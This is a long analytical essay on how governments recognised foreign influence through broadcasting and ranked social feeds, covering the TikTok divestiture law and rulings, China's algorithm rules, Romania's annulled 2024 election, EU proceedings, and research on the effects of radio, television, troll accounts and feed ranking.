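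In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram and found that subjects Beijing dislikes, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square killings, were far rarer on TikTok. Critics replied that Instagram is years older and has different users. The comparison also counted what people posted, which is only indirect evidence of what the feed selected.

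Reading the source code shows only part of how a ranking behaves, because much of that behaviour comes from numbers that the models learn from data. American officials concluded that even if they could verify every line of TikTok's code, China could still exert influence through commercial features that a code review would miss. Researchers have separately tested, in experiments on feed ranking, whether a tilted feed changes people's opinions.

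### Ranked feeds arrive before anyone objects

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, the month the site opened to the general public, and by late 2009 it sorted the feed by popularity by default. YouTube favoured videos that attracted clicks until March 2012, when it began to favour those that kept people watching. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched the app outside China in 2017. In August 2018 it relaunched TikTok in the United States by merging it with Musical.ly, a lip-synching app it had bought.

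Ranking matters more on TikTok than it did on early Facebook. Facebook's software mostly arranged posts from friends and pages that users had chosen to follow. TikTok's software picks from strangers' uploads, so a user who follows nobody still gets a full feed.

According to the D.C. Circuit, the executive branch first became concerned about China's influence over TikTok in 2018. In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agency heads that reviews foreign takeovers, sent ByteDance a questionnaire about its purchase of Musical.ly. Like the Foreign Office's confidential letter of 1933, the questionnaire does not count as an objection on the record. In October 2019 two senators, the Democrat Chuck Schumer and the Republican Tom Cotton, publicly asked the intelligence agencies to assess TikTok, partly as a possible channel for foreign influence campaigns.

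President Trump made the first clear objection from the government itself in his executive order of 6 August 2020. He focused mainly on the data that TikTok collected, but he also warned that the app might carry disinformation that benefited the Chinese Communist Party. Federal courts blocked the order because it exceeded his powers. Days after issuing it, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, but that order was on hold for a long time while the Biden administration negotiated.

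### Beijing guards the algorithm, then regulates it

On 28 August 2020, three weeks after Trump's first order, the Chinese government added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed a licence from Beijing to sell its algorithm abroad. The rule resembles the US Navy's effort in 1919 to stop Marconi from acquiring a powerful transmitter, since both treated a technology as an asset that rivals should not have. It does not count as recognition, because no one in Beijing was objecting to what recommendations did to the Chinese public.

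China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. The rules forbid companies to use these algorithms to endanger national security or to manipulate search rankings and lists of trending topics. Companies must promote "mainstream" values, which in practice means the Communist Party's, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Any service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people has to register its algorithm with the regulator.

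These rules apply to Chinese companies such as ByteDance, whose news app Toutiao had ranked stories for each reader since 2012. Foreign platforms were already blocked. Beijing worried that private software built to attract attention would displace the editors the party controlled, so its rules fit the definition of recognition only loosely. They address ranking as a danger to political order, whether a foreign state or anyone else exploits it.

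### Two grounds in the American courts

In August 2022 ByteDance made its last offer to American negotiators. A new subsidiary, whose senior managers the American government would approve, would run TikTok in the United States. Oracle, an American software company, would inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine, and the government could order a shutdown in certain circumstances. Officials rejected the offer because ByteDance would keep control of the code and some American data would still reach China. They also doubted that they could tell if the company broke its promises.

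Congress then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or lose distribution of the app in the United States. The House approved it by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. Any sale had to end all operational ties with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

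The government defended the law on the grounds that China could collect data on some 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw. On 6 December 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that either ground was compelling by itself. The court also thought the law did not threaten free speech, because a new owner could show the same videos, including Chinese propaganda. It cited the old limits on foreign holders of radio licences as a precedent.

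The evidence of manipulation was thin where it mattered most. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence of China coercing TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. It relied instead on an inference with several steps:

- Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the security authorities.
- The Communist Party has a committee inside ByteDance, which in 2022 had at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers.
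- ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand.
- TikTok's American operation depended heavily on ByteDance, so it "would try to comply" with a similar demand about American feeds.

The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. They accepted the government's forecast and held that the government need not wait for a risk to materialise. The law professor Eric Goldman criticised the ruling in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* because he considered the concern still conjectural. In its reply brief to the Supreme Court, TikTok (2025) argued that the law did not mention covertness and that the record was full of complaints about videos anyone could see.

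Both criticisms have some merit, but the first is weaker than it seems. If ranking can be tilted without leaving public traces, American feeds would probably show no evidence of interference whether or not China had interfered. The censorship abroad is better evidence, although most of its details remain secret.

On 17 January 2025, two days before the TikTok ban was due to start, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. It based the decision only on data collection, and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, since the House committee's report focused overwhelmingly on data. The Court left open whether preventing manipulation could justify such a law, and it did not rely on the classified evidence.

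The justices cited concerns about data collection to justify even the ban on cooperation over the algorithm. ByteDance trained its recommendation models on American users' behaviour, so sharing the algorithm meant that data would keep flowing to China. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, was glad that the court had not endorsed the other ground, preventing covert manipulation of content. He wrote that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'".

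The strongest American measure against a ranking system rests legally on a fear of espionage. It still counts as a binding rule here because the government named manipulation as one of its two reasons and the law's text covers the recommendation algorithm. A reader who requires influence to be the main reason could reasonably exclude it.

### Who ranks American feeds now

Trump, who had first tried to force a sale, declined to enforce the law after returning to office in January 2025 and spent the year arranging a deal. *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, 2025) reported that December that the parties to the signed deal included Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government. The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, MGX and the American firm Silver Lake each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20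 per cent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled.

The joint venture announced that it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Chinese officials had earlier said that ByteDance would license the algorithm. The joint venture therefore now has formal control over American feeds, but it started from ByteDance's design. It is debatable how well this fits a law against "any cooperation" over the algorithm, but the law leaves the decision to the president, and Trump had already approved the plan.

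American officials have since become less worried about TikTok. Government lawyers concluded that federal agencies could use it again, despite a 2022 law that keeps it off government devices, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). Mike Masnick notes there that ByteDance remains an owner and that Americans never had to change apps, and he infers that the original alarm was baseless. That goes too far, because the sale was supposed to change who could give orders about the ranking, and users could not see such a change in the app. But the reversal does suggest that Washington's concern was always about one particular owner. MGX's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and the law does not cover him because it names only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries.

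Within days after the deal closed, some users complained that videos critical of Trump were getting no views, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, and would have had the same difficulty with a complaint about Beijing.

### Romania and the European rules

On 6 December 2024, the day of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent who declared no campaign spending, had come first on 24 November with about 23 per cent of the vote after a surge on TikTok. Romanian intelligence described a "highly organized" campaign by accounts posting identical messages (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

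The country's defence council also complained about the ranking. It said that TikTok had not labelled Georgescu's videos as those of a candidate, and that they therefore escaped the restrictions that made his rivals less visible. TikTok replied that it had acted within 24 hours when the authorities contacted it about videos without the required identifiers.

An outside group can change a ranking without changing its weights by feeding the software false signals. In the invented example, suppose thousands of fake accounts share the election clip, and the software raises its predicted chance that a mildly interested user will share it from 0.10 to 0.13. With *w* still at 2, the clip scores 0.56 against the dance routine's 0.54 and reaches the same 18 million people as when the company changed the weight.

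TikTok reported in 2025 that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) describes a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that promoted Georgescu and a far-right party in comments. The article dates the network to December 2024. If the accounts were active then, and not just caught then, they cannot explain the November result.

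It is also not settled that Russia was behind Georgescu's rise. Romanian journalists reported in December 2024 that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) argues that it is premature to say the EU's Digital Services Act failed in Romania, and that nobody can know whether stronger or more proactive measures would have changed the result. Romania barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won.

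The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from their recommender systems. Platforms must also explain the main factors in their rankings and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These duties apply whether the threat comes from a foreign state, a domestic party or the design of the software.

The European Commission, which enforces the act, ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve its data on election risks. Twelve days later it opened formal proceedings over the manipulation of TikTok's recommender systems and the company's handling of paid political content (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said there were "serious indications" that foreign actors had used TikTok to interfere.

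The case has moved slowly since. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts, a pace that two Romanian members of the European Parliament called "unacceptably slow". In February a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described TikTok as "extremely cooperative", according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). By October the Commission was adding evidence from other European elections. It could fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach, but almost two years after the annulled vote it had not announced a finding on elections.

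On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed probably breaks the act, because it keeps serving similar videos to people who linger on material about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns mental health rather than foreign influence. According to Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026), this was the first time the Commission had found that a platform's recommender system might violate the act. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

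### The ranking or its owner

American law treats ranking as a security danger only when a foreign adversary controls it. An American owner who raised the weight in the example to spread the election clip would break no national security law. The First Amendment would probably protect the decision, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a platform's choices about what to show are a form of speech. The D.C. Circuit used this holding to support the TikTok law, reasoning that China should not have a power over public debate that the Constitution denies to the U.S. government.

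The EU regulates how platforms rank content and has used its powers against American companies. In January 2025, the Commission demanded internal documents on X's recommender system and recent changes to it. Germany was five weeks from an election in which X's owner, Elon Musk, was openly backing the far-right Alternative for Germany. Regnier told Romanian journalists in October 2026 that the Commission wanted to be sure no technology executive had interfered in a vote out of personal preference. This concern is broader than strategic influence because it includes executives who are not working for any state.

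The table measures the American and European lags for ranked feeds from September 2006, when Facebook launched News Feed. Measuring from 2009, when Facebook made sorting by popularity the default, would shorten those lags by about three years. The EU first objected in April 2018, when a Commission paper on online disinformation blamed algorithms for amplifying false stories spread by domestic and foreign actors. The EU's standing body is the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies platforms' algorithms for every kind of risk.

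| Start date | First official objection | Standing body | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked feeds, September 2006 | 14 years (August 2020) | none | 17½ years (April 2024), for TikTok only |
| United States, TikTok's relaunch, August 2018 | 2 years (August 2020) | none | nearly 6 years (April 2024) |
| China, Toutiao, August 2012 | no clear date | existing regulator | 9½ years (March 2022) |
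| EU, ranked feeds, September 2006 | 11½ years (April 2018) | 16½ years (April 2023) | 16 years (October 2022) |
| EU, possible first hostile use, November 2024 | −6½ years (April 2018) | −1½ years (April 2023) | −2 years (October 2022) |

The last row assumes that a foreign state was behind the Romanian campaign. The table has no such row for the United States, because the US government never showed that China had biased the ranking of Americans' feeds. Pew Research Center surveys found that 21 per cent of American adults used TikTok in early 2021 and 33 per cent in 2023, so Trump's order came a year or two before the app was widely used.

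China's figure would be two years shorter if the count ended with the general content rules of March 2020, which already directed platforms to build official priorities into their recommendation models. The American figure of 17½ years is the least meaningful in the table because it runs from the start of ranked feeds in general to a law about one company's owner. The United States still has no binding rule on ranking itself.

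## Missed signals and false alarms

The dates alone don't show whether a government judged a threat well. A long lag counts against it only if it had evidence it should have acted on, and deciding that means weighing the evidence without hindsight. A short lag counts in its favour only if the danger was real, which requires measuring how foreign broadcasts, false accounts and biased feeds affected their audiences.

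### Signal, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter supplied the terms "signal" and "noise" in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. In her usage, a signal is evidence that points to an enemy's coming action, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence that surrounds it. According to Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), she found that American intelligence had the relevant material but also far more irrelevant material, and that a good deal of the evidence supported the wrong interpretations.

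A decoded message from September 1941 shows the difficulty. In it, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. At the time, the request fitted a general interest in the American fleet nearly as well as it fitted preparation for a bombing raid, because Japanese officials were also collecting reports on ships at Manila, Panama and the American west coast. The connection to a raid is easier to see after the attack that December.

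A simple ratio makes that comparison exact:

strength of a signal = chance of seeing the evidence if the threat is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if the threat is not coming

Evidence with a strength of 1 is noise, and anything above 1 is a signal. Forecasters update a forecast by multiplying the odds by the strength. If an official puts the chance that a new foreign station will cause serious trouble at 1 in 50, the odds are 1 to 49. A report that is five times as likely if trouble is coming as if it is not raises the odds to 5 to 49, or a chance of about 9 per cent. The official has received a signal and is still right to think that trouble is unlikely, so failing to act on a signal is not always a mistake.

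Historians are badly placed to estimate such ratios because they know how events turned out. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, measured how knowing the outcome affects such judgements in experiments published in 1975 (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted 2003). He gave students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other groups was also told that one of the outcomes had happened, although for most of them this was false. All the students then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. Those who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those told that Britain had won gave it 57.2 per cent.

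Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and students judged the reported outcome more likely in every one. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The reported outcome also affected how relevant they found the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that Britain had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, he asked students who had read an outcome to answer as though they had not, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

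FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records three later attempts to repeat these experiments. One, with 890 participants, confirmed the bias in 2021. The other two failed, including one in 2025 whose authors thought the original result hard to reproduce, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Hindsight bias*, a later account of his career, Fischhoff wrote that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced him because it showed how people came to blame the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals buried in noise.

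### Four candidates

Three tests help to separate a missed signal from one that only a later reader can see:

1. The evidence was available to the government concerned at the time.
2. It pointed to the threat more than to its absence, so its strength was above 1.
3. It reached someone with the power to act.

Evidence that fails any of these three tests was visible only in hindsight. If evidence passes all three and the government did not act, the government either missed it, because nobody in a position to act understood it, or saw it and set it aside.

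| Candidate | Available? | Pointed to the threat? | Reached someone able to act? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: the Foreign Office's letter on Soviet broadcasts, March 1933 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seen and set aside |
| Satellite television: Al Jazeera's interview with Osama bin Laden, June 1999 | Yes | Hardly | Probably | Visible only in hindsight |
| Social platforms: the Internet Research Agency's leaked plans, June 2014 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Missed |
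| Recommender systems: Facebook's findings on angry reactions, before September 2020 | Not to governments | Somewhat | Not in government | Visible only in hindsight |

Radio is the easiest case, because the people who described the danger were also responsible for answering it. The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists procrastination and "decisions protracted by internal disagreement" among the ingredients of surprise. The Foreign Office's five years of consideration match that description. Its letter described the right medium and audience, but it was about Moscow. The Arabic broadcasts that finally moved ministers came from Bari, in Italy, and had not started when the letter was written.

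Al Jazeera's interview fails the second test. CNN had interviewed bin Laden in 1997 and ABC in 1998, so a channel with no ill will towards the United States would have wanted the same scoop. The interview was about as likely with or without ill will, which puts its strength near 1. It looks like a warning now because the attacks followed and bin Laden then sent Al Jazeera his recorded messages.

By contrast, the Internet Research Agency's plans for posting in English on American websites had an obvious foreign target, since a company hired only to praise the Russian government at home would have had no use for them. The third test is in doubt. Anyone in Washington could have read the plans on BuzzFeed, but no public record shows that a responsible official understood what they meant. If the former officials who spoke to Politico in 2017 were right that national security staff received warnings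 in 2014, the better verdict is "seen and set aside". However, they were speaking after the election, when the company's activities were widely known, and Fischhoff's students overestimated their own foresight once they knew how events had turned out. A memo from 2014 would be much better evidence than the officials' recollections.

By making people angry, a foreign propagandist could have exploited the extra weight Facebook gave to angry reactions, but governments did not know about the weight until Frances Haugen's disclosures. Facebook's own staff had found the link between angry reactions and misinformation, so it would be closer to the truth to say that the company saw the problem and set it aside.

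People remember all four candidates because trouble followed. A fair assessment of officials would also have to include the warnings that looked just as serious but came to nothing, and nobody has compiled those. Schelling also considered alarms that go off so often that someone disconnects them.

Satellite television is the clearest false alarm. In 1972 the Soviet Union feared that foreign states would beam propaganda directly into Soviet homes, but no state had done so on any scale by the time the country dissolved in 1991. Other cases are harder to classify, because a government that acts on its fear may prevent the very thing that would have shown whether the fear was justified. China stopped most private use of satellite dishes after 1993, so nobody can say how uncensored foreign channels would have affected Chinese opinion.

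### Radio and television

Germany between 1928 and 1933 is close to an experiment on radio, because the content of its broadcasts changed sharply twice. Until 1929 programmes were largely educational and cultural. The democratic Weimar government then introduced political news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations carried Nazi propaganda.

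Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used transmitter locations, transmitter power and terrain to predict how well each locality could receive the signal. They combined this with local figures for radio subscriptions and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception. As a check, they found that reception made no difference to outcomes from before radio carried political news.

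The government's radio news slowed the Nazis' rise. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent. Five weeks of Nazi control of radio had the opposite effect. If radio had gone off the air in January 1933, they estimate, the party would have won 41.0 per cent that March instead of 43.9. The 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

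That effect is modest, but the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won just under 52 per cent in March 1933, so a loss of 2.9 points could have cost them their majority, unless those votes had gone to the allies. It is still much smaller than the effect Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed that August, when he said the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Some historians think his boasts about his own work misled later writers. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings during the campaign.

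Once the dictatorship was secure, radio propaganda increased deportations of Jews and anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places where anti-Semitism had deep roots. Adena and colleagues measured those roots by pogroms during the Black Death and votes for extreme nationalists in 1924. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of anti-Semitism, propaganda reduced both deportations and letters. Deportations at that stage often followed denunciations by neighbours, and learning that the state would tolerate anti-Semitic acts would not by itself have made anyone less willing to denounce a neighbour. The reductions therefore suggest that radio also changed people's minds.

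The broadcaster here was Germany's own government, which had no domestic competition. No comparable estimate exists for Moscow's talks to British workers or Bari's programmes for Arab cafés, but a foreign station that had to compete with domestic ones probably changed fewer votes.

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu extremists founded in 1993, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which between half a million and a million people died. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) measures the station's effect on the violence by using Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals in a pattern that has little to do with local politics. It compares how much of each village could receive RTLM with the number of people prosecuted there for violence during the genocide.

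Participation rose by 12 to 13 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the station's coverage. The station accounted for an estimated 51,000 of roughly 509,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent. Another station that did not broadcast incitement had no such effect, so reception alone was not the cause.

RTLM's effect on the militias spread mostly through neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could hear it and another 16,000 through the influence of neighbouring villages, together 29 per cent of the 77,000 militia cases. He attributes another 29,000 participants to the station, but they are only about 7 per cent of the 432,000 who took part without belonging to organised groups. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited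 others face to face.

These figures measure reception, which is only a proxy for listening. Many Rwandans had no radio, and a village with good RTLM reception may have had few regular listeners. The estimate also applies poorly to foreign propaganda. RTLM spoke for the people in power and told listeners they could kill and loot without punishment, which a foreign station cannot credibly promise.

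Ukraine in 2014 is the closest of the three to strategic influence, since a state was broadcasting to another country's voters. Russia had just annexed Crimea, and a separatist conflict was growing in the east. Because of the terrain, Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not others nearby. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) used precinct results and a survey of individuals to compare how the two groups voted in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections.

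Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Russian television substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties in the area. They attribute the increase mainly to changed opinions, not just to higher turnout among existing supporters. People who had supported pro-Russian candidates moved further that way, while those hostile to Russia either ignored the programmes or moved in the opposite direction. The average effect favoured pro-Russian candidates because the border region already leaned towards Russia, and the same channels might have lowered the pro-Russian vote in western Ukraine. The signal came from ground transmitters, so the study shows that hostile television can change votes, but not that satellites carried the threat.

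### False accounts and ranked feeds

The Internet Research Agency's posts reached very large numbers of Americans, but reach is a poor measure of influence. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. The surveys began in April 2016, so the study could compare each person's views before and after the main campaign.

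Exposure to posts from the Russian accounts was uneven. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of it, and 10 per cent for 98 per cent. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the final month, users saw an average of 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

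Eady and colleagues then estimated how the vote would have changed if nobody had seen the Russian posts. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78, which includes zero. The upper end is almost exactly Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. A rise of 0.78 points among those users would be less than 0.2 of a point across the whole electorate, unless they voted far more often than other people. Users' attitudes to issues and their views of how far apart the candidates stood did not change meaningfully either.

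The study could not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, so its finding of no correlation does not rule out a causal effect. It also covers only one platform. Facebook has released no similar data linked to votes, and the stolen e-mails that Russia published were a separate operation.

Random assignment became possible in 2020, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academic researchers change the feeds of consenting users around that year's election. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order for three months while the rest kept the usual ranking. This group spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not measurably change. A second experiment removed reshared posts from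 Facebook feeds, which cut the amount of political news people saw and slightly lowered their knowledge of current events, but had no measurable effect on polarisation. Another experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also had no measurable effect on polarisation.

A separate experiment recruited about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and paid a randomly chosen minority to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the vote, with the rest as a comparison group. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the threshold for statistical significance set in advance.

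Critics pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranking that people gave up was milder than usual. A newer experiment on X also suggests that turning off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

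The 2020 experiments took the ranking away from Facebook users who had lived with it for years, and the same change had no effect on X. If Facebook works as X does, the results show less than they seem to. The experiments tested whether removing a ranking undoes its influence, which leaves open whether the ranking had already influenced people.

Another experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, reordered posts without the platform's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, about 1,250 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among those who saw less of this material and colder among those who saw more. The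 researchers compared the shift with about three years of change in American polarisation.

Two points is a small shift, and nobody knows how long it lasted. Still, it came from reordering posts that other people had written, which is the method American officials feared China might use on TikTok. The experiments make it more plausible that this method could work, but they provide no evidence that anyone has used it for strategic influence.

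### The case that alarm outran the evidence

Gavin Wilde, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that American leaders have been making the same mistake for a century, assuming that the media have a direct and powerful effect on an unstable, easily manipulated public (*From Panic to Policy*, 2024). He begins with the 1920s and 1930s, when the journalist Walter Lippmann and several contemporaries made this assumption as they reflected on their work rallying Americans behind the First World War. Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, concluded that government had a duty to lead such a public towards the right goals. The political scientist Harold Lasswell wanted officials to protect democracy by systematically manipulating their own citizens.

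Later scholars called this the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" model, because it treats a message as if a broadcaster could inject it into a passive audience. The label was partly a caricature. By mid-century, researchers such as Joseph Klapper had concluded that the media mostly reinforced what people already believed. Researchers turned to subtler effects, such as agenda-setting, in which coverage influences which subjects people think are important. Politicians were slower to give up the older idea. During the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s, many in Washington believed that communist propaganda could weaken the country from within.

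In Wilde's account, social media revived the "hypodermic needle" theory, the idea that media messages directly change what people think and do. Platforms and advertisers had an interest in claiming that data about people's behaviour made them predictable and easy to influence, and after the 2016 election the claim became a national-security concern. Wilde cites Eady and colleagues and the 2020 experiments as evidence against it. He argues that if researchers with good data cannot find a reliable link between what people see online and what they do, foreign intelligence services probably cannot either.

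Wilde accepts that Russia and China try to influence Americans and that states are right to be wary, but he objects to the remedies. Warnings can draw attention to an operation that few people had noticed, and blaming foreigners lets politicians avoid the domestic grievances that make propaganda attractive. Governments may also copy what they condemn, as when US Central Command reportedly ran a small network of false accounts. Wilde would rather see officials work on reducing corruption, being more responsive and making access to policymaking more equal, factors that a survey of 22 democracies linked to trust in institutions.

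His claim about votes and Twitter in 2016 is well supported, but the interwar evidence is more mixed. Lippmann's generation exaggerated the power of radio, though its effect was real. Nazi control of every German station moved the vote by about 3 points in five weeks, which was enough to matter in a close contest. The Weimar government's own broadcasts had hurt the Nazis by slightly more in 1930.

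### Replies to Wilde

A hostile state may want to change more than votes. RTLM changed who joined a massacre, and the Internet Research Agency brought rival crowds onto a Houston street. All of these studies measured ordinary voters, listeners and users, so they would miss influence aimed at officials. Eady and colleagues also point to second-order effects, which come from a country's reaction to an operation rather than from its messages. In the extreme example, Romania's constitutional court annulled a round of a presidential election over a campaign whose sponsor and effect remain in dispute. The annulment is a bigger political consequence than anyone has measured from a set of posts. Wilde could fairly reply that alarm did the damage there, but that damage would still have satisfied a government that wanted to discredit Romanian democracy.

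Average effects can also hide large effects on a few people. About 15 people, one per cent of Eady and colleagues' sample, received most of the Russian posts. If the posts made each of them 20 percentage points more likely to vote for Trump, the average for the whole sample would rise by only 0.2 points, well inside the study's reported interval. Effects in opposite directions can also largely cancel out in the average. If Russian television moved 55 per cent of a district 4 points towards Moscow and the other 45 per cent 4 points away, the average would change by 0.4 points, although the two groups had moved 8 points apart.

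Someone could raise this objection against any finding of no effect, so it is convincing only when researchers name the susceptible group beforehand and then measure it. Adena and colleagues did so with old records of anti-Semitism, and Peisakhin and Rozenas did so with past votes for pro-Russian candidates. In the American case, strong Republicans had the heaviest exposure and were already likely to vote for Trump, so a large hidden effect on their choice of candidate is possible but not very likely.

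Wilde's claim that foreign powers know as little as researchers do is the hardest part of his argument to accept. It fits the Internet Research Agency reasonably well, since the agency worked from outside the platforms and could see little beyond likes, shares and advertising figures. But a company that runs a feed can change the ranking for a random million users, compare them with another million and keep whatever works. In 2020, Meta let academic researchers run a limited version of such experiments for a few months. A state that controlled such a company could run them continuously and would have no reason to publish the results.

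## Why some governments were quick and others slow

China blocked Facebook less than three years after the site opened to the public. American officials took ten years to say clearly that a foreign state was running a campaign there. Writers on law, technology and security have offered at least five explanations for such differences, and each can be tested against the four histories.

### Technology outruns law

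The most common explanation is that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, a mismatch lawyers call the pacing problem. Officials cannot tell at first what a new technology will do, and by the time they can, people and businesses depend on it. If this explanation is right, governments will recognise threats late, and later still as change speeds up. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes a well-known version of the argument by the business writer Larry Downes, who contrasted exponential change in technology with incremental change in law.

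In *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, Salvador (2026) reviewed 62 legal works and found that they attribute legal obsolescence to three properties of technological change. Its complexity makes it hard for lawmakers to understand, its unpredictability leads them to rely on poor forecasts, and its acceleration means that any rule they write soon goes out of date.

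David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a society can still easily control a technology, it knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

Satellite television is the hardest case for this argument, because the Soviet Union objected to it 14 years before starting its own service. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, helps explain this early objection. Parson writes mainly about pollution and safety, and argues that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, so regulators need not wait for it to spread. Although satellites were new in 1962, foreign broadcasts had already reached Soviet homes. Parson expects more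 difficulty where the harm depends on how people behave, as it did on social platforms, where ordinary Americans passed on the Russian posts.

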